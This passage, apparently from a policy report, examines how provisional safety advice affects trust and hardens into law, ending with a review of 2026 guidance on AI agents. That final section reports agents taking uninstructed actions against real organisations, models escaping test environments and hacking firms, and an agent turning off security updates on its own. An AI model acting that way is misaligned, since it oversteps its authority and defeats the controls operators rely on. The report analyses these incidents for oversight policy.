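These averages roughly indicate when a warning that advice may change is worthwhile. For expertise, the warning raised ratings by 0.18 points when advice had changed and lowered them by 0.29 when it had not, so it breaks even if the chance of a change is 0.29 / (0.29 + 0.18), or 62%. For trustworthiness, the gain was 0.28 and the loss 0.19, so the break-even chance is 40%. Both percentages are very imprecise because the differences are so small. Still, they suggest attaching the warning to the recommendations that will probably change. An agency that expects to revise its barrier advice in April should say so beside that advice. Printing "all our advice may change"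 at the top of the document would also weaken the password advice, which the agency doesn't expect to revise.

This experiment differs from an agency's situation in three ways. First, participants read the message minutes before hearing about changes that had mostly happened months earlier and that they largely knew about. So a good explanation may help even after the event, but nobody tested whether readers in April remember a warning from January. Second, the message came from researchers. Readers may take it for an excuse if it comes from the agency that is changing its mind, and Gretton and colleagues suggest that one person could give the warning and another announce the change. Third, all the changes described were towards more caution. People may be more forgiving when an agency starts strict and relaxes, or they may resent having taken precautions that proved unnecessary.

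#### Admitting uncertainty before a contradiction

Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, studied a choice closer to the one an agency faces. In November 2020 they asked 328 British adults to imagine a government representative announcing a vaccine. One group read a confident announcement that the vaccine was 60% effective and would significantly reduce infections. The other read that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise figure, and that it would "hopefully" reduce infections. Both groups then learned that, according to the most reliable research, effectiveness was nearer 40%.

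The two groups trusted the representative equally after the announcement, so admitting uncertainty did not reduce trust at first. After the contradiction, trust fell in both groups, but people who had read the confident version ended up less trusting (d = 0.34). The uncertain announcement helped even though its range was wrong, since 40% lies outside it.

The experiment doesn't show which part of the announcement helped, because the two versions differed in the range, the explanation and the size of the promises. Participants also only imagined the week between the announcement and the contradiction, and the actual gap was the time it took them to answer some questions.

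In five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans, Kreps and Kriner found that emphasising the uncertainty of COVID-19 projections lowered trust in science in some contexts. Downplaying it could raise support in the short term, but later reversals in the projections could shrink that gain or even reduce trust. An official who expects to change jobs before the correction comes therefore has an incentive to sound confident.

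### Canada after the mask reversal

Experiments isolate one cause by controlling everything else, so they can't show how a reversal affects people who are also watching the news and talking to their neighbours. The best study of this is about masks in Canada. Sheluchin and colleagues analysed 12 waves of a national survey conducted between 20 March and 3 June 2020, with 27,040 respondents.

In late March, while officials were discouraging masks, 5% of Canadian respondents said they wore one. By early June, 63% did. Two comparisons suggest that the new federal advice to wear masks was part of the reason. In Australia, where officials still did not recommend masks for routine use, reported use stayed near Canada's original level. In Quebec, where provincial leaders at first discounted the federal advice, reported use was 22.5 and 18.1 percentage points lower than in the rest of Canada in two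 successive survey waves. The gap had closed by the time Quebec's premier endorsed masks and wore one in public.

Trust in public health officials stayed steady. Trust in WHO fell slightly, which Sheluchin and colleagues attributed to attacks by politicians, since Canadian officials had given much the same advice without losing trust.

Respondents reported their own compliance, and some may have claimed to wear a mask because they knew they should. Masks remained the least common precaution in the survey. The reversal may have held back their use, but nobody can know how many Canadians would have worn masks if officials had recommended them from the start. The survey also ended about two months after the reversal, when many people were rallying behind their institutions.

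The steady trust in Canada is consistent with the experiments. The survey recorded the share of people with a moderate amount or a great deal of trust, and a fall of 0.3 or 0.4 points on a seven-point scale would move few people out of that group. The experimenters also showed participants the changes directly, whereas many Canadians may have noticed only the newest advice.

### Why opinion polls can't settle the question

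*Enhancing Trust in Public Health*, a memo from a Harvard survey programme and ASTHO, the association of state health officials, reports that trust in American health agencies for COVID-19 information peaked in February 2021. It reached its lowest measured level a year later and had recovered slightly by April 2022. This timing does not show that reversals in guidance caused the decline, because vaccines, new variants, school closures and the aftermath of an election campaign could also have affected trust in that period.

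The 2,821 adults in the same survey also said why they thought recommendations had changed. Those with the most trust in their state agency mainly credited science. Most of those who trusted it only "somewhat" thought politics and business had also played a part, and those who trusted it least thought politics and business were the main reasons. People may have lost trust because they saw politics in the revisions, or they may have seen politics there because they already distrusted the agency. A single survey can't show which, and both may be true. Either way, the explanation that "the science changed" mostly reaches people who already believed it.

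The de Beaumont Foundation's *One Year In* (2026) reports a steep drop in trust in the CDC's recommendations across most groups of Americans, while 66% still trusted those of their state health department and 70% those of their local one. Revisions alone probably don't explain why the CDC lost so much more trust, since state and local departments had revised their COVID-19 advice too. A more likely cause is the events at the CDC in 2025, including a change to its web page on vaccines and autism.

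Partisanship makes average trust figures hard to interpret. Hyde (2026), in *Political polarization of trust in science*, argues that trust and distrust in science have both increased as part of a long-term political divide. Suppose 60% of each of two equally large parties trust an agency, and the shares then move to 75% and 45%. A poll that reports only the national figure would still show 60%. That figure could also fall sharply because of one party's leaders, with no change in how the agency worked.

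Trust can also rise while advice is changing fast. In Germany, according to *An anchor in troubled times*, trust in science jumped when the pandemic began, then fell by a smaller amount between April and November 2020. To attribute a fall in trust to a reversal in advice, researchers need to compare similar people who did and did not experience the reversal, as in the Canadian comparison, or survey the same people shortly before and after it.

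### Ranges and vague hedges

Many officials fear that simply admitting uncertainty lowers trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust*, using five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, some participants read that an estimated 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. A second group also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, while a third read instead that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Other participants read about tigers in India or global temperatures, and the topic made no meaningful difference to the results.

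The table shows the combined results of the four online experiments as values of d, compared with giving the figure alone.

| How the uncertainty appeared | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | +0.43 | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Statement in words | +0.88 | −0.55 | −0.21 |

People who saw a range understood that the number was uncertain and trusted it slightly less, as they should, but they thought no worse of the people who had produced it. A vague statement of uncertainty lowered trust in both the number and its producers more than a range did, probably because it left readers to imagine how wrong the number might be.

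The fifth experiment took place on the live BBC News website on 15 October 2019. Some readers of an article on the labour market saw an unemployment rate of "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)", and others saw the figure without the range. The 1,531 readers who answered a short survey trusted the statisticians equally, whichever version they saw.

Kerr and colleagues repeated the comparison in 12 countries between March and May 2020, with 10,519 people. Participants read that about 17% of people aged 70–80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care, and some also saw the range, a wide one from 10% to 34%. The range lowered ratings of the source by 0.06 points out of 7, too little to distinguish from chance. A vague statement lowered them by 0.12. In a follow-up with 2,309 people in the UK, neither format affected ratings of the source, whether the figure described current deaths or a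 forecast. None of these formats raised trust, so an agency shouldn't expect candour to increase it.

People can react to stated uncertainty in opposite ways, which averages hide. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier research, reports that 25% to 49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial explanation. Stated uncertainty makes people trust evidence and its source less when the evidence agrees with what they already believe, but makes the evidence easier to accept when it contradicts them. A security chief who already fears AI agents may therefore think less of an agency that hedges its warning, while an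 enthusiast may think more of it. But van der Bles and colleagues found no such pattern when they divided people by their attitudes to immigration, so the effect may depend on how closely the evidence relates to the belief.

#### What this means for a label

The label "Certainty: low" on the barrier advice expresses uncertainty in words, the format that did worse in the experiments. But the experiments tested what researchers call direct uncertainty, which is about a number itself, while a GRADE rating mostly describes indirect uncertainty, which is about the quality of the evidence behind the number. The experiments therefore don't show how readers would respond to the rating. It still seems sensible to put the barrier test results beside it, with their margin of error.

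When an agency has no figures, as with the damage AI agents do in ordinary firms, it shouldn't invent a range to look precise. It can at least say specifically what it doesn't know and what evidence would settle the question.

The word "interim" in a title could easily go unnoticed. When van der Bles and colleagues added only the word "estimated" before a number, participants did not find the number any more uncertain. A full-sentence caveat may not reduce trust, since Kerr and colleagues cite an experiment on estimates of the UK's economic output in which saying that the figure would probably be revised had no effect on trust in the source. That experiment is the closest test of a provisional label, although a statistic is easier to revise than a recommendation that has cost somebody money.

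### Disagreement, and doubt about settled questions

When two agencies confidently give opposite advice, the reader has to decide whom to believe as well as what to do. The results on ranges don't apply here, because they concern an agency admitting uncertainty rather than agencies disagreeing. Gretton and colleagues cite research in which people found a pair of conflicting studies less informative than a pair that agreed. They also cite a survey in which people who reported seeing more conflicting advice on nutrition were more confused and more dismissive of nutrition science. The survey shows only a correlation, and people who already doubt nutritionists may notice more conflicts.

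Disagreement between governments can affect compliance. In Quebec, people mostly followed the government they felt closer to, and the federal advice took effect late. *Trust in scientific institutions and experts* describes a similar quarrel in Finland in autumn 2021, when the health institute proposed looser restrictions than its own ministry wanted. If two AI safety bodies disagree about network barriers, they would do better to publish one document that explains the disagreement than two that ignore it. A firm can act on guidance that says both bodies recommend limiting permissions but disagree about whether barriers add much.

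Officials can also express too much uncertainty. In 2025 the CDC replaced a statement that vaccines do not cause autism with one saying that studies had not ruled out the possibility, although a large body of research had found no link. For *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026), Robert Böhm and colleagues had 2,989 American adults read the old text, the new text or neither. CIDRAP's *Words matter* reports that people who read the new text thought vaccines were riskier, were less willing to get recommended vaccines and trusted the CDC less, whatever their politics.

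Each participant saw at most one version, so their distrust was a reaction to the doubt rather than to the reversal. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026), the researchers aren't arguing against openness and want officials to express uncertainty in proportion to the evidence. By that standard, an AI agency shouldn't hedge everything to be safe. An AI agent cannot misuse a password it never had, so an agency that adds "more research is needed" to advice about withholding passwords makes a firm fact look like a guess.

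### Silence, late warnings and false reassurance

Officials who worry about reversing their guidance tend to overlook the harm of saying nothing. The evidence of harm is clearest for false reassurance, which is one way of doing too little. The president's early downplaying made Americans less responsive to a later projection, and the confident vaccine announcement lost more trust once people saw it contradicted.

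Batteux and colleagues also review studies from other fields. After learning of a terrorist attack, people found forecasters who had admitted uncertainty more credible and less blameworthy than those who had not. Investors likewise thought worse of forecasters who had sounded certain and been wrong. In a study of geological forecasts, however, sounding certain made no detectable difference after an unlikely event occurred.

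There is less evidence on how late warnings affect trust. Finnish professors and doctors accused their national health institute of underestimating the pandemic and responding too slowly, but their criticism doesn't show how much trust the wider public lost.

Researchers have mostly studied silence by asking people what they felt was missing. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Of these, 265 said that scientists' and politicians' communication had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. About 61% of the 265, or about a fifth of the whole sample, felt that key information had been missing, including information on harms and uncertainties, while 91% of the 265 blamed communication they couldn't understand. People often misjudge why they hold an opinion, and hesitant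 people may give a reason because it sounds respectable. The survey also had no comparison group that had received fuller information. *A comparative analysis of experienced uncertainties in relation to risk communication* reports similar findings from interviews in four countries, where uncertainties that officials left unaddressed could affect trust and compliance.

None of these researchers compared an agency that kept quiet about a real hazard with one that had to retract a warning about a hazard that wasn't real. An agency would need that comparison to replace the timing model's invented trust losses with measured ones. Until someone makes it, officials will probably overestimate the harm of reversals relative to silence, because a reversal, unlike silence, gives critics two contradictory documents to quote.

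### Would engineers react in the same way?

None of these studies asked about AI safety bodies or revised advice on AI, though people in the field have taken an interest in them. AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* describes work by van der Bles and colleagues and concludes that expressing uncertainty numerically to the public is fine. That is a fair summary for numbers, but an agency advising on AI agents often has no good numbers to give.

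Applying these experiments to an institution is risky for three reasons. Researchers took most of the ratings within minutes, so the effects may fade within a week, or build up if newspapers keep mentioning the same reversal. Many participants were judging imaginary announcements, or a vague group such as "public health authorities", and had nothing at stake. The participants were also members of the public, mostly recruited online, whereas the readers of AI guidance are largely engineers, auditors and managers.

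Professionals could be more forgiving, because they know from their own work that evidence changes and can read the test results themselves. The best evidence for this is a survey in which most of the stroke guideline users who responded trusted the living version more than the static one, though very few responded. Professionals could also be harsher, because they are the ones who bought the barrier. Their reaction to the CDC's autism page suggests that they look at the grounds for a change. In CIDRAP's *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*, Alison Singer, president of the Autism Science Foundation, objected that "the facts don't change because the administration does". A few quotations can't show how common that view was, but an engineer could make the same complaint about an AI agency that reversed its advice after a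 change of government without citing new tests.

An AI agency could test whether a full label and a forewarning affect how many firms act on a later revision. In January it could send half of its mailing list the barrier advice with both, and the other half the same advice as a single line marked "interim". In April it would send everyone the same revision, and in July it would ask how many firms had acted on it. About 385 firms in each group would give the customary 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60% compliance.

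The hardest part would be getting firms to answer. Only about 1% of the stroke guideline's mailing list replied to its survey, and at that rate the agency would need nearly 80,000 addresses. The agency would do better to recruit firms beforehand and phone them.

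## When provisional advice becomes a lasting standard

If an agency withdraws its barrier advice in April, some firms may be unable to remove their barriers, because by then a customer's contract, an insurance policy or a statute may require what the agency only suggested.

Payments that continue after the agency withdraws its advice can change whether it should issue the advice at all. In the first case of the timing model, issuing was the better choice by 7.2 to 5.6, assuming that firms stop paying once the advice is withdrawn. Suppose instead that contracts make them pay 1 a month for another year. There is a 0.7 chance that the barriers are useless and the firms waste this extra 12. That raises the expected cost of issuing from 5.6 to 14, so the agency should wait. About ten weeks of these payments would be enough to change the decision.

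### How advice acquires force

In a negligence case, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care. Official advice is evidence of what a careful firm would have done, but it is rarely conclusive. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive forecasts. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court didn't accept common practice as an excuse. Similarly, a court could find a firm negligent even though it followed the barrier advice, or excuse one that had a good reason to ignore it. Many firms will follow the advice anyway to avoid having to argue the point. A claimant's lawyer can also quote the recommendation and leave out its low certainty, which is easier when the two are on different pages.

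Large buyers can turn advice into a condition of doing business. NIST wrote its Special Publication 800-171, on protecting sensitive government information, as a guideline. The US Defense Department then put it into contracts and gave suppliers until the end of 2017 to comply. Insurers also have a reason to use official advice, because they have few past claims involving AI agents to base prices on. A national cyber agency's checklist is a convenient substitute for that data, even if the agency marked half of the items "conditional".

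Once provisional advice becomes a standard, firms hire compliance staff, buy software and train auditors to suit it. Changing the standard makes some of that work worthless, so people who disliked the advice when it appeared may later defend it.

Regulators have more direct ways of making guidance bind. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies how other agencies work, made recommendations on guidance in 2017, based on interviews with 135 people in government, industry and campaign groups. It describes three situations in which a firm has little practical choice:

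- The firm needs the agency's approval before it can act.
- Inspectors return often, and nobody can comply perfectly with the underlying law, so the firm wants a reputation for good faith.
- Defending an enforcement case would cost too much even if the firm won.

Officials also have legitimate reasons to apply guidance rigidly. If they let one firm do things differently, its competitors may complain of favouritism. An agency can therefore make its guidance binding in practice without intending to.

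Most AI safety bodies can't approve products or punish firms, so their advice has force only when others, such as insurers, require firms to follow it. That makes exceptions harder to get, because a regulator can tell a firm that its alternative is acceptable, but the NCSC can't waive an insurer's condition.

### State laws that refer to NIST's framework

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as voluntary guidance and expected to review it, with formal outside input, by 2028. Legislators in two US states wrote it into law well before then.

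Colorado's AI Act of 2024 applied to firms that used AI for important decisions about people, such as hiring or lending. As Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains, these firms had to take "reasonable care" and could demonstrate it by maintaining a risk management programme consistent with NIST's framework. That would have turned NIST's voluntary guidance into something close to a legal standard of care.

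The act never took effect. A federal court stayed its enforcement in April 2026, and on 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement. The new law has no duty of reasonable care, no compulsory risk programme and no affirmative defences, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says it will take effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it. Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing for No Longer Exists* (2026) said firms that got ready for the original law had prepared for "the wrong thing". That is a little harsh, because a programme built on NIST's framework may still be useful in Texas.

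The Texas law, in force since 1 January 2026, includes a defence that seems to protect a firm that follows NIST's framework and finds its own violation through an internal review. The clause, as quoted by DLA Piper (2025), covers a defendant who discovers a violation in one of several ways, and the reference to NIST leads into the words "an internal review process". This clause might not protect a firm that followed the framework but first heard of the violation from the state's attorney general. Davis Polk's *Texas governor signs Responsible AI Governance Act* describes the defence more broadly, as available to a firm that substantially complies with the framework.

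The Texas clause refers to the "most recent version" of NIST's profile for generative AI, or to another recognised framework, so the statute doesn't keep citing an outdated edition. But this also lets NIST's staff change a legal defence in Texas without a vote there, and a firm could lose its protection on the day NIST publishes a revision. Ohio's 2018 data security law addresses that problem by giving firms a year to adapt after NIST revises its cybersecurity framework. A law that cites interim guidance needs a similar grace period and a rule for what happens if the issuer withdraws the guidance without replacing it.

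### China's binding "Interim Measures"

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023, are binding rules rather than guidance. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, regulators can order it to suspend the service. "Interim" refers only to how long the rules are meant to last, but they have no expiry date, and regulators still apply them more than three years later.

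In China, providers must file a generative AI service with the authorities if it could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of recent filings, reports a total of 1,245 services filed by 31 October 2026, including 133 added in September and October. Local offices had registered another 955 applications that use a model already on file. Providers must also show users the model's name and number.

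Five Chinese agencies also used the label "interim" in April 2026 for rules on AI companions and similar services, which took effect on 15 July. Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026) says providers may not aim to replace users' social lives or make users dependent. A week before the rules took effect, Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Китай ужесточает контроль над ИИ* (2026) reported that the largest developers had begun switching off their AI characters. Those developers evidently treated the interim rules as binding, and a foreign firm that treated them as optional would be making an expensive mistake.

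### Rules for keeping guidance optional

The FDA has more experience than most agencies with guidance that firms treat as law. In 1995 a group of medical device makers petitioned it for greater controls on how it wrote and issued guidance (FDA, 2000). The regulation that followed, set out in FDA's *Good guidance practices* (2019), requires every guidance document to state prominently that it isn't binding. Staff can't use words such as "must" or "shall" except to describe existing law. A firm may take another approach that satisfies the law, and anyone may ask the FDA at any time to revise or withdraw a document.

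FDA employees may depart from guidance only with a good reason and a supervisor's agreement. A firm that wants to do something different may therefore have to convince both the employee and the supervisor, which it can avoid by following the guidance.

The regulation also requires the FDA to review its guidance periodically but sets no deadline, and old documents accumulate. In August 2013 the agency identified 23 drafts from before 2010 for withdrawal, according to *New FDA Guidance on the Finalization of several FDA Draft Guidances*. Its website now links to more than 2,700 draft and final documents. The FDA explains in its *Report and Plan on Best Practices for Guidance* (2024) that finishing drafts competes with its other work for limited resources.

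To make guidance less rigid, the Administrative Conference recommends that an agency publish its reasons when it accepts an alternative approach, so that other firms can use the same argument. If frontline staff refuse an alternative, someone other than their direct superior should hear the appeal. For drafts that may linger, an agency can set a date on which each one automatically becomes final or lapses.

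The Conference opposes requiring written consultation on all guidance, partly because an overstretched agency might leave documents in draft indefinitely. It also fears that officials who had consulted widely on guidance might come to see it as an adequate substitute for rules.

An AI safety body can adopt the FDA's wording rules with little effort. It can't hear appeals against an insurer, so it has to address insurers and large buyers in its guidance. The barrier advice could include this sentence: "Please do not make this a condition of a contract or policy before we review it on 12 April 2027." Some insurers and buyers would ignore the request, but a firm could at least show it to them.

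### How the FDA ended its COVID-19 guidance

The FDA normally invites comments on important guidance before using it. On 25 March 2020 it announced in the Federal Register (2020), the US government's official journal, that it expected to issue COVID-19 guidance for immediate use and take comments afterwards. Its regulation already allowed this where earlier consultation was "not feasible or appropriate". The agency later issued more than 80 such documents.

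Most of them were to last only as long as the public health emergency, which ended on 11 May 2023. Two months earlier, the FDA announced in the Federal Register (2023) what would happen to the 72 still in effect.

| Plan | Documents | Example of subject |
|---|---|---|
| End with the emergency on 11 May 2023 | 22 | Relaxed enforcement of the egg safety rule |
| End 180 days later, on 7 November 2023 | 22 | Nutrition labels on chain restaurants' menus |
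| Keep for 180 days and rewrite | 24 | Returning refrigerated lorries to food use after they had stored human remains |
| Keep, because the emergency did not set their duration | 4 | How mutations of the virus affect tests |

Fewer than a third of the documents ended with the emergency, and the FDA kept 46 others in effect for another 180 days. It had good reason to, because many of the documents relaxed a rule, and firms that had changed their operations needed time to change them back. Others contained advice that was still useful.

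Coe (2023), in *FDA updates guidance on developing drugs for Covid-19, replacing pandemic-era version*, reports that the FDA did not revise five documents by the November deadline and extended them instead. One was its guidance on developing COVID-19 drugs, issued in May 2020 and revised in February 2021. The replacement, which FDA (2023) announced on 24 November, has no end date. The emergency advice therefore became permanent after three and a half years, but only after the agency had reconsidered it twice.

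Some companies and other commenters later asked the FDA to keep consulting in advance, with only rare exceptions. In its 2024 plan, the FDA committed to doing so except when public health requires immediate action, when a law or court order requires it, or when the new policy is less burdensome and consistent with public health. An AI agency could reasonably borrow the first exception for a flaw that attackers are already exploiting.

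### Three ways for advice to end

The FDA tied most of its documents to the end of a declared emergency. AI agencies have no such emergency, so they have to choose another rule for how long their advice lasts. Under automatic expiry, advice lapses on a set date unless the issuer acts. Under mandatory review, the issuer must reconsider the advice by a set date, but the advice stands if the issuer does nothing. Open-ended advice has no date and stands until the issuer replaces or withdraws it.

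| Design | The measure proves useless | The measure proves vital | The issuer loses its budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic expiry | Ends on the set date at the latest | Lapses unless the issuer renews it in time | All the advice lapses, good and bad |
| Mandatory review | Ends if the reviewers notice | Continues | The date passes and the old advice stands |
| Open-ended | Stands until somebody objects | Continues | Readers see no change |

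Automatic expiry is the best way to remove useless measures. Few people complain about a harmless precaution, so open-ended advice to take one can last for years, as happened with advice on disinfecting surfaces. Mandatory review is better than leaving advice open-ended, but it depends on reviewers examining each recommendation properly, and a tired panel can confirm forty in an afternoon without doing so.

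For a vital measure, mandatory review is better than an expiry date. If advice to keep a way of halting AI agents expired because a panel met a month late, some firms would drop the measure and others would conclude that it didn't work. Mandatory review keeps the advice in force while still requiring the agency to check it.

The hardest test is when the issuer loses its budget, which is a realistic prospect given that CAISSI had no permanent leader in November and had stopped publishing its research. Under mandatory review, the guidance then stays in force indefinitely, although readers can at least see that the issuer missed its review date. Under automatic expiry, all the guidance lapses, including the advice about passwords.

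No single design passes all three tests, so the agency should combine mandatory review with an instruction, in each recommendation's label, for what to do if it misses the date. The timing model suggests how long readers should then continue. Following the advice is worthwhile while pH, the expected monthly harm averted, exceeds the monthly cost C. Suppose that pH halves every h months as agents change. If nobody reviews the advice, it stops being worthwhile after

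t = h × log₂(pH / C)

With p = 0.3, H = 10 and h = 6, barriers that cost 1 a month are worth keeping for about nine and a half months without a review. If they cost 2.5 a month, that falls to about seven weeks. Advice to withhold passwords, with p = 1, H = 10, C = 0.2 and a half-life of five years, is worth keeping for 28 years, so an expiry date would serve no purpose. These inputs are guesses, but the results differ so much that even a rough estimate should show which recommendations need an expiry date.

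None of the designs automatically updates a contract or statute that has copied the advice. A buyer can keep a contract in line with the agency's changes by referring to "the NCSC's current advice" instead of pasting in the text of January 2027.

### Whether weak advice displaces stronger law

Some people worry that interim advice makes proper regulation less likely. Once an agency has published something, legislators can treat the problem as dealt with, and firms can point to their compliance as proof that a law is unnecessary. If legislators do pass a law, its drafters may copy the advice, including the compromises the agency made because it was in a hurry. The problem is worse when following a framework protects a firm from liability, because the firm then has less reason to take any precaution the framework leaves out.

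The Administrative Conference also warns that when an agency promises in guidance to enforce a law less strictly, the people whom the law protects lose that protection, often without having had a say. The FDA issued guidance of this kind when it relaxed enforcement of the egg safety rule, and the people who ate the eggs had no chance to comment beforehand.

The reply is that legislators need experience, and advice is an easy way to get it. The Administrative Conference of the United States' *Adoption of Recommendations* (2017) urges agencies to learn from different regulatory approaches by collecting data from before a rule exists until long after. If a thousand firms try network barriers voluntarily, officials can learn what the barriers cost and which firms can't use them before anyone writes a penalty into law.

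Colorado's experience offers some support to both sides. Legislators there went straight to detailed duties and repealed them before they applied, so nobody found out whether annual impact assessments reduce discrimination. But *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) attributes the repeal to complaints from industry and the federal government, which better evidence might not have overcome. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, from the privacy campaign group EPIC, objects that the replacement removes important safety and testing requirements. Interim advice didn't cause this loss of stronger law, and NIST's framework was part of the law that was repealed.

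Provisional advice can inform later legislation only if somebody records how it works in practice. If an agency publishes advice and never asks who followed it, legislators have an excuse to wait and no evidence to use when they do act. Within a year, the agency should publish how many firms adopted each measure, what it cost them and what still went wrong. It can also say in advance what result would lead it to ask for a binding rule. For example, it might ask for one if, after a year, fewer than half of the firms that let agents control critical systems can stop those agents immediately.

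## AI agent guidance issued in 2026

The agencies that wrote guidance on AI agents in 2026 had to make the same choices about timing, labels and revision as in the invented barrier advice. They published four main documents between May and November.

### The sequence

Six cyber agencies released *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May, according to the Australian Signals Directorate. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) announced it on 30 April, probably because of the time difference. The agencies recommended more than 100 practices for people who design, build, deploy or run agents, and illustrated the dangers with hypothetical cases.

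Real cases followed in the summer. In a British government-backed assessment in July, researchers found 19 instances across 10 test runs in which agents took autonomous actions involving real people or organisations, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies also said their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations.

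The NCSC first referred organisations to the security fundamentals in its existing guidance, as Allison reported in the *UK Defence Journal*. On 20 August it published interim advice, drawing on its own research, in a blog post called "Managing the cyber risk of agentic AI". ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, describes the intended readers as designers and operators in public bodies and in companies of every size.

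*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which agents act without instructions. Three US bodies released it on 16 October: NIST's centre CAISSI, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend civilian networks. Its full title ends with "in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation", using the US government's new name for AI (SI for short), so an engineer abroad who searches for guidance on AI agents could easily miss it.

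*Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026), an American paper, is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents, though it says the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy them. It focuses particularly on unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards.

On 12 November the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre published *Securing AI testing environments*, for organisations that test agents' cyber skills. It excluded agents in everyday production use and referred readers to the May guidance for the broader risks. Both autumn documents are mainly for testers, probably because the summer's incidents happened during tests. Organisations that only run agents, such as a hospital or a bank, still have to rely mostly on what the agencies wrote in May and August.

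More guidance was in preparation by early December. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, announces a report on a meeting that more than 400 people attended on 14 May. It lists an update to NIST's general guidelines on responding to cyber incidents as future work, but gives no date. The report appeared 172 days after the meeting, when the October practices were already out. On 24 November, NIST opened a draft for public comment with *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the amount by which AI raises people's ability to do something.

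The next deadlines come from the White House. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies made these commitments voluntarily, in an accord with the president, but a company with an outside auditor will find minimum standards harder to ignore than suggestions. If the task force borrows from the October practices, their first version will have become a standard in about 15 weeks. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA, which helped write those practices, was not on the task force in early October.

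### How the documents compare

The table shows days from the July assessment as ranges, measured from both the first and the last day of that month.

| | May: six agencies | August: NCSC | October: NIST, NSA and CISA | November: Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days since the July assessment | Came before it | 20–50 | 77–107 | 104–134 |
| Evidence cited | Hypothetical cases, existing security frameworks | The NCSC's own research, recent incidents | Incidents in general terms, existing security standards | The May guidance |
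| Stated certainty | No ratings; evaluation methods "still evolving" | No ratings reported; practices likely to change | No ratings in the list of ten practices; "emerging approaches" | No ratings beside the key actions |
| Status label | None | Interim | Voluntary, version 1.0 | "Publication" |
| Review-by date | None | None reported | None in the introduction | Web page shows the last review, 12 November |
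| Update triggers | None | Completion of formal guidance | "New technical solutions", unspecified | Readers should improve their own tests after incidents |
| What it replaces | Nothing | Nothing reported; follows the May guidance | Builds on NIST's existing frameworks | Adds to the May guidance |

The agencies were fairly quick. The NCSC took about as long as WHO allows for an emergency interim guideline, or a few weeks longer, and the American bodies took about as long as WHO allows for rapid advice. The agencies probably lost little by moving quickly, because they mostly adapted security practices they already trusted.

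The agencies did less well at labeling which practices are proven. In its section on privileges and authentication, the May guidance recommends giving each agent only the permissions its task requires. A few lines later, it recommends scoring agents for reputation and trust, and presents both recommendations the same way. Security engineers have relied on minimum permissions for decades, but the agencies cite no evidence that reputation scores work for agents. A ten-person firm that can manage only ten of the 100 practices therefore gets no help from the guidance in choosing them.

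Of the four, only the August post is clearly interim guidance, because the NCSC said it would replace the post. The October practices are a borderline case. "Version 1.0" suggests that a version 2.0 will follow, and the authors expect new technical solutions to "reshape the details of implementation", but that prediction about technology doesn't commit them to a revision. The May guidance is provisional in substance, since it describes the field as immature throughout, but its authors never committed to revising it.

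The October paper defines two terms that future guidance could use. A "control incident" is an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take those actions. A "near-miss" is an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one.

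Two examples from the May guidance show what counts as a control incident. In the first, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security update and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. This is a security incident but not a control incident, because somebody instructed the agent to do it. In the second, an agent assigned to keep a system running turns off security updates to avoid restarts. Nobody asked for that, so it would be a control incident if the consequences were significant and the operator had at least an implicit policy of installing updates.

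An agency could use definitions like these to write an update trigger such as "a confirmed control incident that damages an outside organisation's systems". A trigger such as "any incident of severity 3 or above" isn't possible yet, because severity scores are listed among the areas for future work.

### "Low-risk and non-sensitive tasks"

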